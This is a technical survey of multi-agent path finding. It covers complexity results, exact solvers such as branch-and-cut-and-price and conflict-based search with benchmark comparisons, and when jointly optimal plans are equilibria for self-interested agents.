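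Geft's proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic that asks whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause offers up to three alternatives, such as "*x* or *y*". Geft represents each variable by a long corridor one cell wide and each clause by an agent that must pass through the corridor of one of its variables. The agent for "*x* or *y*" travels down, and the agent for "not *x* or not *y*" travels up. Two agents going in opposite directions cannot use the same corridor unless one waits for the other, so if no agent is to be delayed, each corridor must carry traffic in one direction only. That direction determines whether the corridor's variable is true or false. Here, one agent can go down through *x* and the other up through *y*, so *x* is true and *y* is false. A fast way to tell whether all the agents can travel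 without delay would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

If every self-interested agent can take the path it would choose on an empty map, their interests don't conflict, and the planner needs neither tolls nor orders. Geft's proof shows that even checking whether this is the case is NP-hard.

The question becomes easy if all traffic runs in the same general direction. When agents move only down or right, Geft's method answers it in time proportional to the number of agents times the number of cells. The method uses prioritised planning, starting with the agents furthest to the right, and each agent prefers moving right to moving down.

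### When agents stay at their goals

Even a single fleet of interchangeable agents can be hard to plan for if the aim is to minimize the sum of costs. If agents disappear when they arrive, as drones do on landing, this is still a flow problem, because a unit of flow can leave the network at a goal at time *t* for a cost of *t*. If agents stay at their goals, as warehouse robots do, the problem is NP-hard, as Ma (2026) proved in *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard*.

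Ma gives a small example in which the relaxation fails. Five cells, *a*, *L*, *c*, *R* and *b*, form a row, and a sixth cell, *h*, is attached to the middle cell *c*. Robots start at *a*, *L*, *R* and *b*, and the goals are *L*, *c*, *R* and *h*. The robots at *L* and *R* start on goals but block the robots behind them.

In one of the best plans, the robot at *L* moves to *c* and then to *h*, while the robot at *a* moves into *L* behind it. The robots at *R* and *b* wait one step and then move to *c* and *R*, respectively. The arrival times are 2, 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 7.

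No plan does better. The robots at *a* and *b* can only get out through *L* and *R*, so neither *L* nor *R* can have its final occupant at time 0. If both had theirs at time 1, the two original occupants would have moved to *c* in the same step and collided. The arrival times at *L* and *R* therefore add up to at least 3. If a robot reaches *h* at time 2, it must be in *c* at time 1, so *c* gets its final occupant at time 2 or later. If *h* is filled at time 3 or later, the arrival time at *c* is still at least 1, because no robot starts there. Either way, the arrival times at *c* and *h* add up to at least 4.

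The relaxation reaches 6 by splitting robots. In the first step, half of the robot at *L* moves to *c*, and half of the robot at *a* moves up into the free space. The same happens on the right, so *c* holds one whole unit. In the second step, that unit moves to *h*, another half moves to *c* from each side, and the remaining halves at *a* and *b* move up. At time 2 every goal holds one full unit. The arrival times at *c* and *h* are both 2. Half of the unit at *L* has been there since time 0, so the arrival time there counts as 1, and the same is true at *R*. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6.

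A real robot at *L* either stays and blocks the one behind it or makes way and gives up its arrival at time 0, but the relaxation lets half of the robot stay and half make way. If robots disappeared on arrival, the true optimum would be only 5. The robot at *L* would finish at time 0, and the robot from *a* could drive through the empty cell to *c*. Meanwhile, the robot at *R* would go to *h*, and the robot at *b* would move to *R*.

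The hardness proof relies on the same kind of blocking. For each variable in a 3-SAT formula, Ma places two robots on goal cells that serve as gates, one for "true" and one for "false". In a plan with no wasted steps, exactly one of the two leaves and opens its gate, and the robots that represent clauses can pass only through open gates. Edelkamp's remark that optimal anonymous planning takes only polynomial time is right for the makespan, but Ma's result rules it out for the sum of costs with agents that stay, unless P = NP.

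### Agents that must stay in contact

Minimising the makespan for interchangeable agents also becomes hard if the group must stay together. *Even Loose Proximity Constraints Make Makespan-optimal Unlabeled Multi-agent Pathfinding Hard* (Suzuki and Okumura, November 2026) studies agents, such as drones relaying radio messages, that can communicate over a distance of at most *r* moves. At every step, each agent must be able to exchange messages with every other one, either directly or through agents in between.

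If *r* is at least the greatest distance between any two cells, the rule has no effect and the problem is a maximum flow again. But for any *r* from 2 up to a limit that can grow almost as fast as the number of cells (of order |*V*|^(1−*ε*) for |*V*| cells and any fixed *ε* > 0), it is NP-hard to tell whether two steps are enough. Checking whether one step is enough is easy. Approximating the best makespan within a factor of less than 1.5 is also NP-hard, because a plan that takes more than two steps takes at least three, so such an approximation would answer the two-step question.

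### Lower bounds and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. An algorithm whose running time doubles with each extra agent and one whose running time doubles with every hundred extra agents both take exponential time, but the second is far more useful. Theorists therefore also look for conditional lower bounds, such as "if 3-SAT takes at least this long, path planning takes at least that long."

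Lower bounds on running time usually assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with *N* variables and *M* clauses in time 2^o(*N* + *M*), where the exponent grows more slowly than the size of the formula. Geft and Halperin (2022), in *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding*, use this assumption by translating a formula into a planning problem on a grid with only three rows, where the numbers of agents and cells grow in proportion to the formula. An algorithm that minimised total distance in time 2^o(*n*) for *n* agents, or 2^o(|*V*|) for |*V*| cells, would then solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. The translation must be compact because, if the number of agents grew with the square of the formula's size, the same argument would exclude only exponents that grow more slowly than √*n*.

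In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a 3-SAT algorithm, cited by Suzuki and Okumura, whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. Geft and Halperin's exponential lower bounds depend on the hypothesis, so they are no longer established. This does not mean that a faster planning method exists. Geft and Halperin translate formulas into planning problems, and using the new algorithm for planning would require a translation in the opposite direction. The obvious one uses a variable for every combination of agent, cell and time step. With so many variables, an algorithm with a slightly smaller exponent may not be faster than a direct search through the agents' joint positions.

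Their proof that the problem is NP-hard on three-row grids still holds, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The new algorithm does not settle whether P = NP. The main results of *The Parameterized Complexity of Coordinated Motion Planning* (Eiben, Ganian and Kanj, 2023) and *Exact Algorithms and Lowerbounds for Multiagent Pathfinding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2023) do not use the hypothesis either.

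Fioravantes and colleagues prove that some versions of the problem are W[1]-hard. This is evidence that the exponential part of the running time cannot be confined to one quantity, such as the number of agents. The evidence depends on a separate assumption, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies. The refutation of that hypothesis does not contradict the assumption, but it removes one of the arguments for it.

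Suzuki and Okumura's own lower bound applies to any limit on the speed of 3-SAT algorithms that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of variables, so it does not depend on the old hypothesis. If someone proves a weaker limit of this kind that is consistent with the new algorithm, a corresponding limit for planning will follow.

### What makes a particular case hard

Hardness proofs concern the worst cases, so a particular problem may be easier to solve. The table gives results on finding the smallest makespan for agents with individual goals when some feature of the problem is limited. "Tractable" means the running time is a polynomial multiplied by a factor that depends only on the limited quantity.

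| What is limited | Map | Result | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Grid without obstacles | Tractable | Eiben and colleagues |
| Number of agents | Any | W[1]-hard | Fioravantes and colleagues |
| Makespan, to a constant | Grid without obstacles | NP-hard | Eiben and colleagues |
| Makespan, to 2 steps | Planar (no crossing connections) | NP-hard | Fioravantes and colleagues |
| Number of agents and makespan | Any | Tractable | Fioravantes and colleagues |

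The number of agents matters because the number of joint positions grows exponentially with it. Three agents on 1,024 cells have about a billion joint positions, and ten have about 10³⁰. Theorems showing that the problem is tractable for small teams are not yet practical tools. Eiben and colleagues bound how often a robot that loses no time needs to turn, but the bound is 3*k*^*k* for *k* robots, or 9,375 for five. Letting agents enter the map later does not remove the difficulty. *Routing Multiple Agents Below the Sum of Distances* (2026) proves that one such variant is W[1]-hard, even if no cell has more than three neighbours.

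A short horizon makes the program smaller but does not make the problem easy, as the table shows. With many agents, even two steps leave enough choices to encode a hard problem.

The shape of the map can matter more than its size. *Solving Multiagent Path Finding on Highly Centralized Networks* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is NP-hard even on branching maps without loops that have only 11 dead ends. It is also NP-hard on such maps when only nine cells are not dead ends, as when many docks share a few central cells. It is tractable if all but a few cells connect directly to one another. Few real floors look like this, though the paper mentions dense networks with a few docking stations.

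Congestion depends on how the routes overlap as well as on the number of agents. *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs* (Yu, 2015) recommends building maps so that opposing streams share fewer paths, as highways do. But Geft and Halperin's three-row grids are hard even though all agents travel in the same general direction. There, agents that have reached their goals block the shortest paths of those still to come.

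A useful measure of congestion is the difference between the cost of the best joint plan and the sum of the agents' costs if each had the map to itself. At the junction with equal costs, the difference is one step. Geft notes that the work of search-based solvers may grow exponentially with this difference, and that the difference is sometimes much smaller than the number of agents, which may help explain why some large cases are quick to solve.

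A crowded map can still be quick to solve. *Polynomial-time Configuration Generator for Connected Unlabeled Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2025) used an integer program to plan for interchangeable agents that must stay next to one another. On an empty 8 by 8 map, the average solving time stayed below a quarter of a second even with 30 agents, which fill nearly half the cells. On a 32 by 32 map with obstacles, the solver often found no plan within 300 seconds, and it failed more often as the number of agents grew.

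Open space can also make the problem hard, because it gives agents many equally short paths. An agent that must go five cells right and five cells down has 252 of them. If another agent crosses the same area at the same time, every combination of their shortest paths may collide, and a solver that rules out one collision at a time has to work through a great many before it establishes that one agent must wait. Geft reports that this pattern, which needs only two agents, significantly slowed several leading exact solvers until researchers dealt with it explicitly.

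## How do exact solvers cope with so many possible paths?

The path model of a busy grid has too many variables to write down, but nearly all of them are zero in the best plan, since 100 agents use only 100 paths. Most collision constraints don't affect the answer either, because they apply at places where agents wouldn't meet anyway. Exact solvers therefore start with a small part of the program and add paths or constraints when the current solution shows they are needed.

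### Adding constraints after a collision

Calliess and Roberts (2013), in *Multi-Agent Planning with Mixed-Integer Programming and Adaptive Interaction Constraint Generation*, do this with the constraints alone. Their method first solves the joint program without any collision rules, so every agent gets its favourite path. It then adds a constraint against each collision it finds and solves the program again, repeating until no collisions remain. At the junction, the first round sends both agents into the centre at time 1. The second round adds the limit on the centre at time 1, which makes agent 2 wait. The method never adds the limit on the centre at time 2.

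Each round's program has fewer constraints than the full one, so, as with the LP relaxation, no real plan can cost less than its optimal solution. If that solution has no collisions, it is the best real plan.

In a second version, each agent starts with its own small program. Agents whose plans collide merge into a cluster and plan together, and clusters whose plans collide also merge. On a large map where few agents meet, the programs stay small. In the worst case, one cluster absorbs everyone, and the method takes longer than solving the full program from the start. Calliess and Roberts tested both versions with five agents on 30 random graphs. Both always found the lowest cost and were markedly faster than the full program. Planning in a fixed order was faster still, but it found no plan on some graphs.

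These programs still have one variable for every move. Adamo, Baldacci and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Multiagent Pathfinding Problem with Time-Expanded Networks*, instead solve a sequence of smaller mixed integer programs on reduced time-expanded graphs until they reach an optimal solution. They report that this method beats a leading exact algorithm on various medium and large cases.

### A pool of paths and a list of prices

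Branch-and-cut-and-price (BCP) leaves out most paths and most constraints. Lam and colleagues give the path model a small pool of paths for each agent, drop the whole-number requirement and leave out the collision rules. The result is a linear program, called the master problem, which may, for example, assign an agent half of one path and half of another.

Solving a linear program also produces a dual value for each constraint, which measures how much the optimal cost would change if the constraint's limit moved slightly. The dual value for a limit on a cell at a given time acts as a price, *ρₖ* ≥ 0, which is high if letting one more agent into that cell at that time would save a lot. The dual value *πᵢ* for the rule that agent *i* takes exactly one path is the current cost of routing that agent, including the prices of the places it uses.

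These values show whether a path outside the pool is worth adding. The reduced cost of a path *p* for agent *i* is

*cᵢLₚ* + Σₖ *aₖₚρₖ* − *πᵢ*,

where *k* runs over the collision constraints now in the master problem and *aₖₚ* is the number of times the path counts towards constraint *k*. The first term is the agent's own cost, the second adds the prices along the path, and the third subtracts what routing the agent costs now. If the result is negative, adding the path may lower the total. If no path of any agent has a negative reduced cost, the current mix is optimal for the linear program with every possible path, including all those the solver never listed. (Lam and colleagues set every *cᵢ* to one, but the argument works for any weights.)

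Suppose the pool at the junction contains the direct path for each agent and one more path, on which agent 1 waits at its start. Counting only delay costs, the solver proceeds as follows:

1. Both agents take their direct paths at a cost of 0. They collide in the centre at time 1, so the solver adds the limit on that cell.
2. Agent 2 has only one path in the pool, so agent 1 must wait, at a cost of 3. The price of the centre at time 1 is 3, and *π*₁ and *π*₂ are both 3.
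3. If agent 2 waited at its start, it would avoid the price and lose 1 through delay, so this path has a reduced cost of 1 − 3 = −2. The solver adds it to the pool.
4. The new master problem sends agent 1 through first and makes agent 2 wait, at a cost of 1. No path has a negative reduced cost any more, and there are no collisions and no fractions, so the plan is optimal.

The solver needed four of the six paths and one collision constraint. In the last step, any number from 1 to 3 is a valid dual value for that constraint. Agents are not charged this amount, although a planner could try charging such amounts as tolls.

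### Finding a path under the prices

The solver can find a path with a negative reduced cost without listing all 10⁴² paths. Nearly all the prices attach to single moves, so each move in the time-expanded graph costs *cᵢ* plus the prices it incurs, and an ordinary shortest-path search finds the cheapest path. Lam and colleagues use A*, which saves work by estimating the remaining cost from each place. They base the estimate on the distance to the goal on a map without other agents. This estimate is never too high, so A* cannot miss the cheapest path. If that path's reduced cost is not negative, the agent has no useful path to add.

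An agent that stays at its goal occupies the cell after its path ends, so its path should include the price of that cell at every later time. Lam and colleagues add an artificial end point that the agent can enter from its goal at any time step, and they assign all the later prices to this last move. The move could also include a contractual penalty for late delivery, because its time is the agent's arrival time.

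Constraints that protect an agent's goal need more bookkeeping. If agent A has reached its goal by time *t* and stays there, agent B cannot pass through that cell at time *t* or later. When this rule carries a penalty, the search adds it to the cost of B's path once, no matter how often B passes through the cell. Normally, when two partial paths reach the same cell at the same time, the search discards the one with the higher cost. But in an example from Lam and colleagues, the partial paths cost 2.5 and 3, and only the second already includes a penalty of 1 that both must incur to reach the goal. At the goal they cost 5.5 and 5. The search therefore records which penalties each partial path has incurred, and keeps both paths here.

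These searches take up most of BCP's running time. A price change in one part of the map could affect any agent, so the solver has to check every agent again. To save time, it stores the prices it looked at in each unsuccessful search and skips the next search for that agent if none of those prices has fallen.

### Cutting off fractional mixes

Once the search finds no more useful paths, the solver checks the mix of paths for collisions, adds any constraints the mix violates, and searches again. The final mix may still be fractional.

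Lam and Le Bodic's *New Valid Inequalities in Branch-and-Cut-and-Price for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2020) gives an example with two neighbouring cells, *A* and *B*. In one step, agent 1 moves from *A* to *B*, agent 2 moves from *B* to *A*, and agent 3 waits in *A*. Agents 1 and 3 clash in *A* at the start of the step, agents 2 and 3 clash there at the end, and agents 1 and 2 clash by swapping places. These conflicts have the same structure as the three slot requests in the first section, and the master problem can again choose half of each action without breaking a limit.

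At most one of the three actions can happen in a real plan, so the solver may add the constraint that their values sum to at most 1. The half-and-half mix violates this constraint because its values sum to 1.5. Such a constraint, called a cut or valid inequality, removes fractional solutions without removing any real plan.

Cuts can also handle agents crossing open space, where each may have hundreds of equally short paths. If two agents enter and exit a rectangle at times that leave neither any slack, they must collide somewhere inside. The rectangle cut therefore allows at most three of the four events (two entries and two exits) to happen at exactly those times, a single constraint that replaces many limits on individual cells.

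BCP includes eleven classes of cuts. Lam and colleagues measured their value by removing one feature at a time and running the solver on 2,215 cases. The full version solved 1,188. Removing rectangle cuts reduced that number by 292, removing the rule about passing another agent's goal reduced it by 188, and removing a class of cuts for agents leaving and entering neighbouring cells reduced it by 62. Removing any one of the other eight classes reduced it by at most 17. Some of these had mattered much more before the developers improved the rest of the program.

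If the mix is still fractional, the solver branches. It first looks for an agent that mixes paths of different lengths. One branch limits that agent to paths no longer than the shortest one in its mix, and the other requires paths at least one step longer. If each agent's paths are all the same length, the solver instead picks an agent and a cell that only some of the agent's paths visit at a particular time. One branch requires the agent to visit the cell at that time, and the other forbids it. To enforce a visit, the path search plans to the cell first and then to the goal.

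Branching on path length determines costs directly, because an agent's cost is its path length times *cᵢ*, whichever cells it uses. Without this rule, the solver solved 299 fewer cases, a larger drop than from removing any other feature.

### Conflict-based search

Conflict-based search (CBS), the main exact alternative, finds the best path for each agent alone and then looks for collisions, without using a linear program. If agents *a* and *b* are both in cell *v* at time *t*, it creates two branches, one that bans *a* from *v* at time *t* and one that bans *b*. Each branch needs a new path search only for the newly banned agent. If two agents swap cells, CBS also creates two branches, each banning one agent's move.

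The sum of the path costs in a branch is a lower bound on the cost of every plan below it. CBS always continues with the branch that has the lowest bound and stops when that branch has no collisions. The split loses no valid plan, because in a plan without collisions at least one of the two agents is not in *v* at time *t*. At the junction, the ban on agent 1 raises the delay cost from 0 to 3, and the ban on agent 2 raises it to 1. CBS continues with the branch that bans agent 2, finds no collision there and stops.

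*Dual-Informed Vertical Expansion for Multi-Objective Node Selection in Anytime Conflict-Based Search* (van Osselaer, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that CBS is a form of branch and bound. CBS relaxes the problem by ignoring collisions except where a ban applies, whereas BCP enforces the collision limits but allows a fractional mix of paths. The bound in CBS is therefore usually weaker, but it takes much less work to compute.

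With the three requests, CBS starts at a bound of 0 because it first gives every agent its slot. It must split its starting branch and both branches of cost 1 before it reaches a plan of cost 2. BCP starts at a bound of 1.5 and needs one split, or none if it adds the cut that allows only one request in total. The branches in CBS also overlap, because a plan in which both agents avoid the cell satisfies either ban. In BCP, one branch requires an agent to visit a cell and the other forbids it, so each plan falls in exactly one branch.

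Weak branching can greatly enlarge the search in narrow corridors. When two agents meet head-on in a corridor, a ban on one of them makes it wait a step, and then they collide again. *Multi-Agent Corridor Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ni and Ye, 2026) puts the number of branches at 2^(*k*+1) for a corridor of length *k*. Newer versions of CBS resolve the conflict with one split. They calculate when each agent could leave the corridor and ban the other from reaching its own exit until it has had time to cross afterwards. CBSH2-RTC, a leading version, uses this rule and similar ones for rectangles and for agents that stop at their goals.

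Lazy CBS records why a combination of bans cannot be part of the best plan, so it never explores that combination again. Suppose two agents collide at the top of a map and two others at the bottom. Ordinary CBS may have to resolve the bottom collision again for every way of resolving the top one, while Lazy CBS resolves it once and reuses the result.

Ni and Ye extend the corridor rule from pairs of agents to groups. When two agents enter from each end, their rule needs one split instead of the pairwise rule's three. On maps they chose for their corridors, with a 100-second limit, the group rule raised the success rate by 8 to 40% and cut running times by 14 to 67% compared with the pairwise version.

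However, the group rule may exclude the best plan. In each branch, one group has to wait until the last agent of the other group could have crossed. If one agent from the right arrives early and another much later, the best order may be the early agent, then the group from the left, then the late agent. Both branches forbid this order. Ni and Ye's proof that the method remains optimal overlooks such cases.

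### Which solver wins, and on which maps?

Lam and colleagues compared BCP with Lazy CBS and CBSH2-RTC on 4,430 cases from 16 maps. Each solver had five minutes per case, one processor core and 8 GB of memory. The cases include 670 on two warehouse maps. The other 14 maps come from a public benchmark, with ten random cases for each number of agents.

| Type of map | Cases | BCP | Lazy CBS | CBSH2-RTC |
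|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses (2 maps) | 670 | 634 | 559 | 593 |
| Cities (2) | 600 | 504 | 510 | 406 |
| Computer games (5) | 1,500 | 592 | 277 | 364 |
| Small grids, empty or with scattered obstacles (4) | 1,060 | 491 | 551 | 415 |
| Mazes (3) | 600 | 181 | 142 | 161 |
| All | 4,430 | 2,402 | 2,039 | 1,939 |

BCP solved 54% of the cases, against 46% and 44% for its rivals, but it was not the best on every map. Lazy CBS was far ahead on the empty 32 by 32 grid, perhaps because open maps produce many repeated collisions that it has to resolve only once, but it did badly on some maps with long corridors. CBSH2-RTC was clearly the best in the maze with one-cell-wide corridors. The totals also depend on the choice of maps. In a larger test by Lam and Le Bodic, an earlier BCP solved only slightly more of the 12,820 cases than Lazy CBS, 6,375 against 6,218.

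Both tests weight every agent's steps equally, so they don't measure how solving times change when some agents' delays matter much more than others', as is usual when the agents have different owners.

Lam and Stuckey (2025), in *Low-Level Search on Time Intervals*, present BCP2-MAPF, a new implementation that searches for paths over time intervals instead of single time steps. The earlier BCP spent most of its time searching for paths, so this was the natural part to speed up. They report that BCP2-MAPF significantly outperforms the earlier BCP, Lazy CBS and CBSH2-RTC.

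CBS has moved beyond fixed time steps. *AOC-CBS* (2026) searches for optimal plans in continuous time and can return a plan before it finishes. More processor cores raised the number of cases it solved by only 6 to 15% on each map, but the gain was large on the hardest cases. An older solver written in a faster programming language was ten to a hundred times faster on easy cases, but AOC-CBS closed most of that gap as the time limit grew.

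### Why the first full plan comes late

A planner that has to act within a minute needs a usable plan more urgently than a proof of optimality. BCP can in principle return a plan at any time, but in practice it often finds its first one near the end of its run or not at all. It spends most of its time on the first master problem, before any branching, and the solution there is usually fractional. It then explores the branches with the lowest bounds first, but integer solutions tend to lie deep in the tree. The solver's general rounding methods don't help much because they only recombine paths already in the pool.

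*Exact Anytime Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Lam, Harabor and colleagues, 2023) combines BCP with LNS2, a fast planner that uses large neighbourhood search and doesn't guarantee an optimal solution. LNS2 starts with paths that may collide and repeatedly replans a small group of agents while the others keep their paths, first to remove the collisions and then to lower the cost.

The combined solver first runs LNS2 for 30 seconds to fill the pool. It then runs LNS2 for 0.2 seconds at each new branch, starting from the path with the largest share in each agent's mix. Any new paths go into the pool, and a better plan replaces the best one so far, which lets BCP discard more branches. LNS2 doesn't account for branching decisions, so its paths may violate them, and the solver has to return to the top of the tree to add the paths and then work back down.

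The test covered 3,850 cases on 12 maps, with 60 seconds per case. On congested maps, the combined solver generally had the smallest gap between its best plan and its lower bound. LNS2 alone did better on two large game maps with little congestion, where the sum of the agents' shortest paths is already a good lower bound because resolving a collision rarely takes more than a few extra steps. The combined solver proved optimality in 36% of the cases, slightly less than the 38% for BCP alone.

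CBS also normally finds no plan until it finds the optimal one. Van Osselaer and colleagues change the order in which it explores branches. Their version starts at the branch with the lowest bound and follows the best child downwards until it finds a plan or can no longer beat the best plan so far, then returns to the branch with the lowest bound. The order doesn't affect correctness, since the solver must still rule out every branch that could contain a better plan. The new order gives early plans with a certified optimality gap and stores far fewer open branches, but it may explore branches that the usual order would never touch.

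### Lagrangian relaxation

It is also possible to set the prices without a master problem. Lagrangian relaxation removes the collision constraints and adds a price to the objective for each one, so that each agent can search for its cheapest path separately. The sum of these paths' costs, including prices, minus the sum of the prices is a lower bound on the best plan. At the junction, with a price of *ρ* on the centre at time 1, agent 1 either pays *ρ* or waits at a cost of 3, and agent 2 either pays *ρ* or waits at a cost of 1. The bound is

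min(*ρ*, 3) + min(*ρ*, 1) − *ρ*.

The bound is 0 when the centre's price *ρ* is 0, rises to 1 at *ρ* = 1, stays there until *ρ* = 3, and then falls. The best prices give the highest bound. *A customized dual ascent algorithm for a class of traffic coordination problems*, by Daugherty, Reveliotis and Mohler, presents a method that improves the bound steadily and reaches the best prices in a finite number of steps. The method was designed for guided vehicles in factories and for ions moving between traps in a quantum computer, and it minimises the time at which the last agent arrives. This objective also links the agents, so the method prices each agent's arrival time as well.

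Gerlach and colleagues note that the best Lagrangian bound equals that of the path model's linear relaxation, and that the best prices are the dual values. Lagrangian relaxation therefore doesn't close the integrality gap. For the three requests, the best price is ½ on each of the three pairwise conflicts. A slot then costs an agent 1 in prices, the same as its side route, and the bound is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Every agent is indifferent between the slot and its side route, so the prices do not determine who gets the slot.

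The same formula gives column generation a lower bound before the pool is complete. In the second step at the junction, the master problem's solution had a cost of 3, and the lowest reduced costs were 0 for agent 1 and −2 for agent 2, so no plan could cost less than 3 − 2 = 1, which is the true optimum. Gerlach and colleagues use such a bound to measure how far the current pool is from optimal.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *New integer optimization models and decomposition-based algorithms for the multi-agent pathfinding problem*, compared a Lagrangian algorithm with a branch-and-cut-and-price algorithm on a stricter problem. After an agent uses a cell, other agents must stay out of it for a set time, which leaves room for vehicles that run late. Both algorithms handled large cases that existing methods could not solve. The Lagrangian algorithm was better at finding good plans, while branch-and-cut-and-price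 gave lower bounds close to the optimum.

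## When is the jointly best plan one that no agent wants to leave?

The joint program's constraints do not rule out plans that some agent would rather leave. In the basic path-finding model, each agent's cost depends only on its own path, so no agent can still improve on the plan with the lowest social cost by changing its path alone. The same is true of many worse plans. Once agents' costs depend on one another, an agent may be able to gain by leaving the best plan.

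### Equilibrium under shared constraints

Let *pᵢ* be the path of agent *i*, *p₋ᵢ* the paths of all the others, and *Jᵢ*(*pᵢ*, *p₋ᵢ*) the cost to agent *i*. Once the others' paths are fixed, agent *i* can choose among the paths that don't collide with them, and its best response is the cheapest of these. A collision-free joint plan *p*\* is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every agent *i*,

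*Jᵢ*(*pᵢ*\*, *p₋ᵢ*\*) ≤ *Jᵢ*(*q*, *p₋ᵢ*\*) for every path *q* that avoids the paths in *p₋ᵢ*\*.

The equilibrium is "generalised" because the options open to each agent depend on what the others do, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium each agent's options are fixed. At the junction, agent 2 can drive straight through if agent 1 waits, but not if agent 1 enters the centre at time 1.

In some games a single function Φ of the joint plan tracks the incentives of every agent. Käfer and colleagues define a generalised potential game as one in which, for every agent *i* and any two paths *q* and *r* open to it,

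*Jᵢ*(*q*, *p₋ᵢ*) − *Jᵢ*(*r*, *p₋ᵢ*) = Φ(*q*, *p₋ᵢ*) − Φ(*r*, *p₋ᵢ*).

An agent that saves two units by changing its path therefore lowers Φ by two as well.

### Why the cheapest plan is an equilibrium

In the path-finding model, agent *i*'s cost, *cᵢLᵢ*, depends only on its own path. When the agent changes its path, the other terms of the social cost stay the same. The social cost is therefore a potential, because it changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost.

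Suppose that, in the plan with the lowest social cost, some agent could switch to a lower-cost path without colliding with anyone. The new joint plan would be feasible and have a lower social cost, which is impossible. The optimum of the mixed integer program is therefore an equilibrium. An equilibrium also exists whenever a collision-free plan does, because one of the finitely many plans within the horizon must have the lowest social cost.

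A nearly optimal plan is nearly an equilibrium. *A Mixed-Logical-Dynamical model for Automated Driving on highways* (Fabiani and Grammatico, 2018) uses the fact that if a plan is within *ε* of the lowest potential, no agent can gain more than *ε* by changing its path. If the solver stops early, *ε* is at most the gap between its best plan and its lower bound. With many agents, this bound is loose for each one. If 500 agents have a social cost of 20,000 and the solver stops at a gap of 1%, one agent might still be able to save up to 200 units, five times the average agent's cost for its whole trip. The planner can find exactly who could gain, and how much, by running one path search per agent with the others' paths held fixed.

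The planner can find an equilibrium even if it weights the agents' costs wrongly. Suppose it minimises Σᵢ *wᵢJᵢ* with any positive weights *wᵢ*. An agent that lowers its own cost also lowers this sum, so the plan with the lowest sum is an equilibrium. When agent 2 exaggerates its delay cost, the program chooses the worse order at the junction. That order is also an equilibrium under the true costs, so choosing an equilibrium does not protect against false reports.

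Under some objectives, an agent may want to leave the jointly best plan. If the planner minimises only the makespan, the plan can include a detour for an agent that still arrives well before the last one, because the detour doesn't change the makespan. That agent would do better on a shorter path.

The argument also requires both agents in a pair to follow the same separation rule. Suppose a lorry must stay 50 metres from a motorcycle, but the motorcycle need only stay 20 metres from the lorry. The motorcycle can then lower its own cost by switching to a faster path that breaks the lorry's rule. The new joint plan is not feasible, so it does not contradict the optimality of the original plan.

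### Many worse plans pass the same test

At the junction, the plan in which agent 2 waits is an equilibrium with a delay cost of 1. Agent 1 already takes its shortest path, and agent 2 could arrive earlier only by entering the centre at time 1, when agent 1 is there. The plan in which agent 1 waits is an equilibrium for the same reason, but its delay cost is 3.

*The ZERO Regrets Algorithm* (Dragotto and Scatamacchia, 2021) describes two standard measures of how inefficient equilibria can be. When agents minimize costs, the price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. In the path-finding model the price of stability is always 1, because the optimum is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy at the junction is 3 if only delay counts. If the cost of the undelayed trips counts too,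 the worst equilibrium has a total cost of 11 and the optimum 9, so the ratio is about 1.2.

Prioritised planning also produces equilibria. Each agent, on its turn, takes the best path that avoids the paths of higher-ranked agents. Any path that avoids everyone else's in the finished plan also avoids the higher-ranked agents' paths, so it was available on the agent's turn and can't be better than the one the agent took. Therefore no agent can gain by switching paths on its own, whatever the ranking and however the planner arrived at it.

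Not every equilibrium comes from a ranking. In the example by Ma and colleagues from the first section, no ranking finds the best joint plan, but that plan is still an equilibrium because it has the lowest total.

Some equilibria are worse for every agent than another available plan. Suppose two robots must pass through a wall with a left gate and a right gate, and each gate admits only one robot at the relevant time. The left gate is on robot A's direct route and costs it 1, while the right gate costs it 2. Robot B's costs are reversed. If A takes the right gate and B the left, neither can switch alone because the other robot is using the gate it prefers. This plan is therefore an equilibrium with a total cost of 4, although swapping gates would reduce each robot's cost by 1. No ranking leads to this plan, because whichever robot planned first would take its preferred gate.

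A plan passes a stricter test if no group of agents can all gain by changing their paths together and paying one another, while the other agents keep theirs. The members can all gain only if the group's total cost falls. The other agents' costs don't change, so the social cost would fall too, which is impossible if it is already at its minimum. The plan with the lowest social cost therefore passes. Any other plan fails, because all the agents could switch to the lowest-cost plan together and share the saving.

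When agent 1 waits at the junction, it could pay agent 2 two units to go second. Agent 1 would save 3 and pay 2, and agent 2 would lose 1 and receive 2, so both would gain 1. Without a payment, agent 2 has no reason to give way, so the worse order remains. Bargaining like this is impractical for fifty vehicles that meet for seconds, and tolls are one substitute.

### Deviating without breaking the rules

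The definition of equilibrium compares an agent's path only with paths that avoid everyone else's. When the planner tells agent 2 to wait, the direct path is not one of agent 2's options, because agent 1 will be in the centre at time 1. The definition gives no reason why agent 2 would keep out of agent 1's way.

One justification is that if agent 1 enters the centre at time 1, agent 2 would save one unit by entering too but lose more than that in the collision. This works as long as agent 1 follows a fixed path. If agent 1 instead brakes whenever another vehicle is about to cross in front of it, agent 2 can edge forward and let agent 1 stop, so that agent 2 saves one unit and agent 1 loses three. A plan that is an equilibrium among fixed paths can therefore stop being one when vehicles react to one another, as most real vehicles do. The alternative is for someone to enforce the reserved places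 and times, as an air traffic authority can.

### When costs depend on the other agents

With congestion, the plan that minimizes the social cost may not minimize the potential. Suppose an aisle takes a robot two minutes alone and four if a second robot also uses it, while a detour takes four and a half. If one of two robots takes the detour, the total is 6.5 minutes, the lowest possible. But that robot can save half a minute by switching to the aisle, which delays the other robot by two minutes. In equilibrium both use the aisle, for a total of eight minutes.

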